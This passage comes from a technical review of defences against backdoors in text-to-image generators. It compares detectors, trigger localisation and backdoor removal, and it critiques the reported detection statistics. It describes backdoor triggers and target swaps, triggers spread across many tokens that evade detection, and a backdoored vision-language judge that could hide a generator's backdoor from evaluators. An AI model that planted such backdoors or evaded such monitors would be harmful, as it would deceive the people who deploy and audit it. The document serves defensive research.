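where η is now the learning rate and h̄ is the part of the trigger's embedding that stays the same across prompts. The adapter then responds most strongly to tokens whose embeddings point in the direction of h̄. A trigger that appears in few training examples leaves a weaker trace.

For the U-Net, TokenScanner divides the sum of the five highest token scores by the sum of the top twenty. If all twenty scores were equal, the ratio would be 0.25. If five tokens scored 10 and the other fifteen scored 1, it would be 50/65, or 0.77. Because the ratio measures how concentrated the response is, a backdoor that changes one object can stand out as clearly as one that replaces the whole picture.

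Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones that they treated as harmless. TokenScanner flagged 96.55% of the backdoored adapters and 10.95% of the public ones. It caught all of the MasqLoRA and Rickrolling style adapters, but only 80% of the VillanDiffusion ones, which target the whole picture. The false positive rate is again mainly a result of the threshold, which they set so that about 10% of the harmless reference adapters would exceed it.

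A trigger whose effect spreads over many tokens is harder to find. In another generator, the secret trigger "pass=9071" raised the scores of more than 900 neighbouring tokens, so the top five no longer stood out from the top twenty. Comparing the top 1,000 with the top 4,000 restored detection, but a defender wouldn't know in advance to do that.

Liu and Zhang also adapted the method to judge individual prompts. This version can check prompts for full models too, if the matching clean model is available. Across 15 attack settings, it flagged 95.9% of triggered prompts and 3.65% of harmless ones. It flagged 99.6% of triggered prompts for EvilEdit but only 69.0% for MasqLoRA's object attack. The harmless prompts for MasqLoRA contained the adapter's advertised word, which also causes a strong response and so makes the trigger stand out less.

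### Which word is responsible, and what it changes

A user who knows only that a prompt is suspicious can reject it but can't tell which other prompts to avoid. T2IShield finds the trigger by cutting the prompt in half and generating a picture from each half. If one picture resembles the one from the full prompt, that half should contain the trigger, and the search continues there. Wang and colleagues report an F1 of 86.4% for this search on attacks that replace the whole picture.

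The search isn't suited to partial changes. Suppose "[trigger] a dog sits in an umbrella on the road" produces a cat in an umbrella. The first half of the prompt alone may produce a cat with no umbrella, and the second half a road with no cat. Neither image closely resembles the original. In that case, the procedure classifies the prompt as a false alarm, even though the detector correctly flagged it.

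NDDL replaces each word in turn with several words that carry little meaning, such as "the" and "of", and checks how far the suspicion score falls. In Li and colleagues' tests, it identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a sentence trigger. The corresponding figures for NaviT2I were 96.8% and 81.5%. TokenScanner ranked at least one trigger token among its top five candidates for 99.4% of backdoored adapters, and ranked one first for 89.4%.

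| Method | What it judges | Finds the responsible word? | Describes the change in the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield | A prompt | Yes, if the whole picture depends on the trigger | No |
| DAA | A prompt | No | No |
| SET | A prompt | No | No |
| NaviT2I | A prompt | Yes | No |
| TNC-Detect | A prompt | No, but it finds the affected denoising steps | No |
| NDDL | A prompt | Yes | No |
| TokenScanner | An adapter | Yes, as a ranked list of candidates | No |
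| BlackMirror | A prompt | No | Yes, for objects, patches and listed styles |

None of the methods that read internal signals describes what changed, but finding the trigger word makes the change much easier to identify. The defender can generate pictures with and without the word from the same starting noise and compare them. Removing any word may alter the scene a little, so the defender should compare several pairs and look for the difference that recurs. If there are only a few candidate words to test, this approach would also help with features the prompt doesn't specify. However, TokenScanner scores single tokens, and nobody has tested whether it would rank "president" or "writing" highly when only the two together activate the backdoor.

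### Disabling the trigger or removing the backdoor

A service can also try to disable triggers without detecting them. Chew and colleagues alter every prompt before it reaches the text encoder. They replace lookalike foreign characters with Latin ones, replace some words with synonyms or translations, and make small spelling changes. With one of their backdoors, the model produced a Chow Chow dog for "beautiful car", but it produced a car when the prompt was misspelled as "beautful car".

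On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this cut the success rate of Rickrolling and textual-inversion attacks from 100% to 0%, but VillanDiffusion still worked 28% to 30% of the time. Chew and colleagues argue that training moves the trigger away from its former neighbours in the embedding space, so a synonym no longer activates it. But Liu and Zhang found that most of the neighbouring tokens they recovered could also activate the backdoor, and BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor also worked for "puppy". Replacing the object's name with a synonym may leave the attack intact, although a filter could easily delete BadT2I's invisible character.

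Papers disagree about the effect on images generated from harmless prompts. Chew and colleagues found that FID improved, while *Trigger without Trace* describes the loss of quality as severe. A misspelt or translated word could easily lead to an image that doesn't match its prompt, and FID may not reflect that mismatch.

Removing the backdoor is harder because the model has to relearn the right picture for the triggered prompt. T2IShield used existing concept-editing methods, which change what the model associates with a word. *Backdoor Sentinel* shows the danger of this with EvilEdit, an attack that made "beautiful dog" produce a zebra. When an editing method called UCE mapped the phrase to empty text, the zebras almost disappeared, but the model didn't go back to producing dogs, and ordinary pictures got much worse.

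The paper's own method, TNC-Detox, starts from one flagged prompt. A language model writes 100 longer prompts that contain the original unchanged, which keeps the trigger in place even though nobody has identified it. A reference model and the backdoored model each generate a picture for every prompt. Training then minimises

‖ε̂(x_ref, t, c) − ε‖² + 0.1 · cos(ε̂(x_ref, t, c), ε̂(x_bad, t, c)),

where x_ref and x_bad are noisy versions of the reference and backdoored pictures, c is the prompt, ε is the noise added to the reference picture and ε̂ is the model's estimate. The first term teaches the model to produce the reference picture for the triggered prompt. The second makes its estimates for the two pictures less alike, which disrupts the path to the attacker's target. Training covers only the part of denoising where the detector found anomalies.

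| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after | Ordinary-picture FID before | Ordinary-picture FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I patch, one-token trigger | 100% | 0% | 39.27 | 43.52 |
| BadT2I patch, sentence trigger | 100% | 0% | 41.19 | 46.62 |
| EvilEdit, dog to zebra | 46.8% | 4% | 36.28 | 44.36 |
| Personalisation, dog to toy | 92.9% | 2% | 54.80 | 35.11 |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%, and the repair took about three minutes on one high-end graphics processor. Ordinary pictures became somewhat worse in three of the four tests. Both training terms were necessary, because with the first alone the attacks still succeeded 39.2% of the time on average.

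The reference model doesn't have to be a clean copy of the same generator, as long as it draws the flagged prompt correctly. Stable Diffusion 1.4, for example, also served as the reference for repairing the larger Stable Diffusion XL. The defender can check the reference model by looking at a few of its pictures for that prompt. This check works when a zebra replaces a dog, but it is much less reliable for a bias that appears in only some pictures and contradicts nothing in the prompt. Each repair also starts from a single flagged prompt, so a model with hundreds of separate backdoors, like those in *Awakening the Hydra*, might need hundreds of correct detections first.

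## What the reported detection rates show

Half the prompts in BlackMirror's tests contained a trigger. On a real service, nearly every prompt is harmless, so a detector with the same error rates would be wrong about most of the prompts it flags.

### When triggers are rare

In Li and colleagues' main test, BlackMirror flagged an average of 95.42% of the triggered prompts and 15.09% of the harmless ones. Let π be the share of prompts that activate the backdoor, R the recall and F the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is then

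πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

The table applies this formula to 100,000 prompts.

| Prompts that activate the backdoor | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,710 | 7,545 | 86.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 9,542 | 13,581 | 41.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 954 | 14,939 | 6.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 15,075 | 0.6% |

A flag multiplies the odds of an attack by R/F, about 6.3, whatever the mixture. Even odds become 6.3 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 become only 6.3 to 999.

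Nobody knows the value of π. People might type an everyday trigger such as "latte" more often than once in a thousand prompts, while an invisible character that only the attacker uses would be far rarer. If the generator has no backdoor, every flag is a false alarm, but the published tables cover only backdoored generators, so they don't show how often BlackMirror would raise false alarms on a clean one.

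Whether this is tolerable depends on how the flags are used. A service that refused every flagged prompt would turn away about one harmless request in seven, which is far too many. Having people review the flags would mean checking about 15,000 images to find 95 attacks. But a service could send flagged prompts to a second generator from another developer, so that a false alarm would only mean generating an extra image. BlackMirror would also suit an investigator who already suspects a prompt, perhaps after a complaint. If the investigator put the probability of an attack at 50% beforehand, a flag would raise it to 86%.

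BlackMirror identifies the deviation it found, so an auditor could pool its reports and look for repeats. Ninety-five reports of an unrequested cat might stand out if the false alarms were spread over many different objects. Li and colleagues didn't test this use, and mistakes that the generator makes repeatedly would also produce many matching reports.

If one prompt in 1,000 activates the backdoor, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct. Raising the threshold doesn't lower it that far. At the strictest setting that Li and colleagues tried, the rate was still 14.3% for BadT2I's dog-to-cat attack and 10.3% for EvilEdit. White-box detectors come closer, but at the rates Liu and Zhang measured for the version of TokenScanner that judges prompts, only 2.6% of flags would be correct. BlackMirror reached a false positive rate of zero for PaaS,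 but that result means little unless we know how many harmless prompts were tested.

### How many cases lie behind each rate

Li and colleagues say they generated 200 prompts for each attack target, but the percentages in their main table suggest that BlackMirror's results come from only 50. For VillanDiffusion, they report a recall of 100%, a precision of 66.67%, a false positive rate of 28.12% and an accuracy of 82%. These figures fit 18 triggered cases, all flagged, and 32 harmless ones, nine of them flagged. The results for the other seven attacks also fit totals of 50. To get the same percentages from 200 prompts, practically every count would have to be a multiple of four.

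The counts below are therefore an inference from the percentages. The last column gives the exact 95% confidence interval for each false positive rate.

| Attack | Triggered cases flagged | Harmless cases flagged | 95% interval for the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 20 of 22 | 4 of 28 | 4.0% to 32.7% |
| EvilEdit | 18 of 21 | 3 of 29 | 2.2% to 27.4% |
| PaaS | 22 of 23 | 0 of 27 | 0% to 12.8% |
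| Rickrolling, whole prompt | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 0.1% to 20.4% |
| VillanDiffusion | 18 of 18 | 9 of 32 | 13.7% to 46.7% |
| BadT2I, patch | 24 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 4.5% to 36.1% |
| Rickrolling, style | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 6.8% to 40.7% |
| BadT2I, style | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 12.1% to 49.4% |

One false alarm in 25 harmless cases gives a rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 20.4%. The difference between that 4% and the 14.3% for BadT2I's object attack could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.35 in Fisher's exact test). Samples this small give little support to fine comparisons between attacks, or between BlackMirror and a rival a few points behind.

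Pooling the eight tests gives a firmer estimate of the false-alarm rate. There were 33 false alarms in 216 harmless cases, or 15.3%, with an interval of roughly 11% to 21% if the cases are independent. Even allowing for the small samples, only 0.5% to 0.9% of BlackMirror's flags would be correct across that range when one prompt in 1,000 activates the backdoor.

In the table Li and colleagues report, BlackMirror's false positive rate averages 7.2% across four object replacement attacks. The rate is below 5% for PaaS and Rickrolling, but 14.29% for BadT2I and 10.34% for EvilEdit. The paper's text nevertheless says that BlackMirror kept false positive rates below 5% on object replacement, and mentions BadT2I and EvilEdit as examples.

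### Who decides whether an attack worked

Li and colleagues used a vision-language model to decide whether each attack had worked. They asked it "Does the image contain {object}?" with the target's name filled in. BlackMirror's second step uses almost the same question to look for the target.

If the two models make the same mistakes, the mistakes disappear from the results. Suppose that 100 triggered prompts produce 80 cats and that both models fail to recognise ten of them. The labelling model counts 70 successful attacks, and the detector finds all 70. The reported recall is 100%, although the detector missed ten of the 80 cats. In the same way, a fluffy dog that both models take for a cat counts as a successful attack and a correct detection. (These numbers are invented.)

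The errors don't always coincide, because BlackMirror can also flag a prompt when the dog is missing from the image. If the labelling model overlooked the cat, that correct flag would count as a false alarm. The direction of the error is therefore unclear, and the ambiguous word "bike" in the motorbike test shows that the error could be large for a single target. People would have needed to check only a few hundred images to settle this.

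Li and colleagues counted failed attacks as harmless prompts, which probably explains the 18 and 32 cases for VillanDiffusion, with seven such prompts moved to the harmless group. This is reasonable for a service trying to block bad images, since the user got a normal picture. It makes less sense for an auditor checking whether the model has a backdoor, because a correct detection on one of those seven prompts would count as a false alarm.

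### A judge with its own backdoor

None of the judge's errors described so far were caused by tampering with the judge itself. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in four vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model BlackMirror uses. The compromised models mostly worked normally, but when an image of people contained a hidden pattern, each model described the people as dogs more than 80% of the time.

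An attacker who controlled both the generator and the judge could try to make the judge report a dog wherever the generator had drawn the attacker's cat. The generator would also have to draw the hidden pattern into its pictures, and Guo and colleagues tested only captions and question answering, not backdoor detection. But if the attack worked and the operator used the same judge to label the test images, the evaluation wouldn't reveal the problem either.

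Operators can check a judge before they rely on it. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared how a suspect model and the developer's official release distribute their attention over the same images, and reached an AUC of 96.6% across two model designs and three kinds of attack. The check requires the suspect model's weights and a clean model of the same design, so a company that rents its judge through a hosted service can't use it. An operator who already has the official release could use that as the judge instead, provided the release is clean.

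### Attacks and generators outside the tests

BlackMirror's three checks match three of the groups in the benchmark that supplied its test attacks, and its list of styles included every style in the tests. The results therefore show how well it detects changes its designers expected.

Extra checks for actions, numbers or more styles would raise the false positive rate, because BlackMirror flags a prompt if any one check finds something. Three independent checks that each flagged 5% of harmless prompts would together flag 14.3%, and ten such checks would flag 40.1%.

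Averages also depend on which attacks the researchers choose. The tests of SET included IBA, the attack whose trigger is a sentence structure, but BlackMirror's tests didn't. On IBA, SET's six rival methods classified between 40.1% and 52.1% of prompts correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Leaving out IBA would have raised NaviT2I's average AUC over the five attacks from 85.0% to 92.5%, and that of T2IShield's covariance test from 69.3% to 85.2%.

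Most of the evidence comes from old generators. Li and colleagues tested BlackMirror on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the main tests of SET used version 1.4. In the NDDL paper, Li and colleagues also tried the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 with the Rickrolling attack, and every detector they tested on both versions did worse on the newer one. Accuracy fell by 7 points for NDDL, 4.2 points for NaviT2I (from 88.0% to 83.8%) and 19.8 points for UFID (from 62.0% to 42.2%). One attack on one newer model can't establish a trend, but the drop is a reason not to assume that the older scores apply to current generators.

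BlackMirror's test prompts are also easy. A language model wrote them in the style of photo captions, and a typical one is "A dog looks up at the blue sky." Real users often write much longer prompts with more objects that the generator might leave out, so BlackMirror's false positive rate would probably be higher on these prompts.

### One detector, several scores

Different teams have tested the same detectors against the same attacks and got very different results. For NaviT2I on EvilEdit, the BlackMirror paper gives an F1 of 68.89% and the NDDL paper an accuracy of 94.8%. For T2IShield on BadT2I, the figures are an F1 of 44.00% and an accuracy of 84.8%. The table gives all the results as accuracy, the share of prompts classified correctly. Its first column is calculated from the published error rates and inferred counts, and uses the dog-to-cat version of BadT2I.

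| Detector and attack | Li and colleagues, BlackMirror | Li and colleagues, SET | Li and colleagues, NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I on EvilEdit | 72.0% | 61.2% | 94.8% |
| T2IShield on BadT2I | 44.0% | 64.4% or 97.0% | 84.8% |
| UFID on BadT2I | 62.0% | 50.1% | 71.5% |

The difference between accuracy and F1 explains very little of the gap between NaviT2I's reported results. In the BlackMirror paper, it caught 62% of triggered prompts and flagged 18% of harmless ones. That gives an accuracy of 72.0%, only about 3 points above its F1. Similarly, an accuracy of 94.8% on equal numbers of triggered and harmless prompts means an F1 between 94.5% and 95.1%.

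The choice of metric can matter more in other comparisons, because F1 doesn't count harmless prompts that the detector correctly lets through. In the BlackMirror paper, T2IShield's F1 was 44.00% on BadT2I's object attack and 22.22% on its patch attack, although the percentages are consistent with 22 correct decisions out of 50 in both tests. The object result is also consistent with a test of 35 triggered and 15 harmless prompts instead of an even split. A detector that flagged every prompt in such a test would have an F1 of 82.4%.

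Thresholds have a larger effect. In the SET tests, NaviT2I had an AUC of 99.9% for Rickrolling, so it ranked nearly every triggered prompt above nearly every harmless one, but its accuracy was only 88.2% because the threshold was badly set. But thresholds can't explain the disagreement over EvilEdit, because NaviT2I's AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, also varied. NaviT2I's designers measured an AUC of 85.5%, while it was 70.8% in the SET paper and 95.5% in the NDDL paper.

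The prompts are a more likely cause. To test detection of EvilEdit, the SET paper used 500 random captions as harmless prompts. For triggered prompts, it used 500 captions containing "cat" and changed the word to "beautiful cat". The two groups differ in subject as well as trigger, so a detector could gain or lose accuracy by reacting to cats. The NDDL paper sampled 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts. NaviT2I compares the most influential word with the others, so a longer prompt gives it a steadier baseline but also more harmless words that might stand out. *Awakening the Hydra* provides some direct evidence that test data matter. With T2IShield and DAA at their default settings, detection of the Hydra attack varied between datasets, and DAA did better on ImageNet.

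Attacks with the same name may also differ. The SET paper tested BadT2I with random captions that need not mention a dog, which suggests it used the patch or style version, whereas the 44.0% in the table is for the version that turns dogs into cats. EvilEdit's success rate ranges from 46.8% to 98.3% across published tests, and a stronger edit should leave a clearer trace inside the model.

The SET paper reports separate accuracies on BadT2I for T2IShield's two tests, 64.4% and 97.0%, while the other two papers give one figure each. The covariance test's score also depends on which attacks it was trained on.

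Which of these causes matters most can't be determined from the published numbers, but they do affect which detector looks better. On BadT2I, the SET paper puts T2IShield's covariance test ahead of NaviT2I, by 97.0% to 93.1%, while the NDDL paper puts NaviT2I ahead of T2IShield, by 96.3% to 84.8%. Both papers compared these older detectors with a new method of their own, so the researchers had little reason to look for the settings that best suited the older ones.

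### What a sound test would report

For each attack, a sound test would first report how many triggered and harmless prompts the detector flagged, how many of each it let through, and how many triggered prompts produced the target. Readers could then calculate any metric and its uncertainty. Failed attacks should have their own row so that a service and an auditor can each count them as suits their purpose.

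The test would need far more harmless prompts than triggered ones. About 200 successful attacks are enough to measure a recall near 95% to within 3 percentage points, but showing with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives. At BlackMirror's 25.5 seconds per prompt, the test would take just under a day for each backdoored model. Researchers should report recall at a low false positive rate chosen in advance, such as 0.1%, instead of at the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test data.

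Some of the harmless prompts should be the triggered prompts with only the trigger removed, so that a detector cannot score well by recognising the subject. Others should come from real users. The test should also include more than one kind of clean generator, because a false positive rate measured on one kind may not hold for others. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measured the false positive rate of its detector, which scans the weights of fine-tuned models, on models that were all trained in the same way. The detector then flagged two of six other clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the scores removed both false alarms, but zero out of six is still compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 46%.

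Human raters should label at least a sample of the images without knowing which prompts contained the trigger. *DPOison-VL* (2026), a study of poisoned training data for vision-language models, includes a simple version of this check, in which the researchers compared their automatic judge with an exact-word rule and with their own reading of the answers. They found close agreement on all three tasks. For images, a second judge from a different developer would help find mistakes that the detector and the labelling model share.

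Finally, someone other than the detector's designers should choose some of the attacks, including targets not named in any of its checks. If those testers also published the backdoored models, prompts and labels, others could run NaviT2I on the same copy of EvilEdit and see which of the reported figures (61.2%, 72.0% and 94.8%) is closest to their own result.
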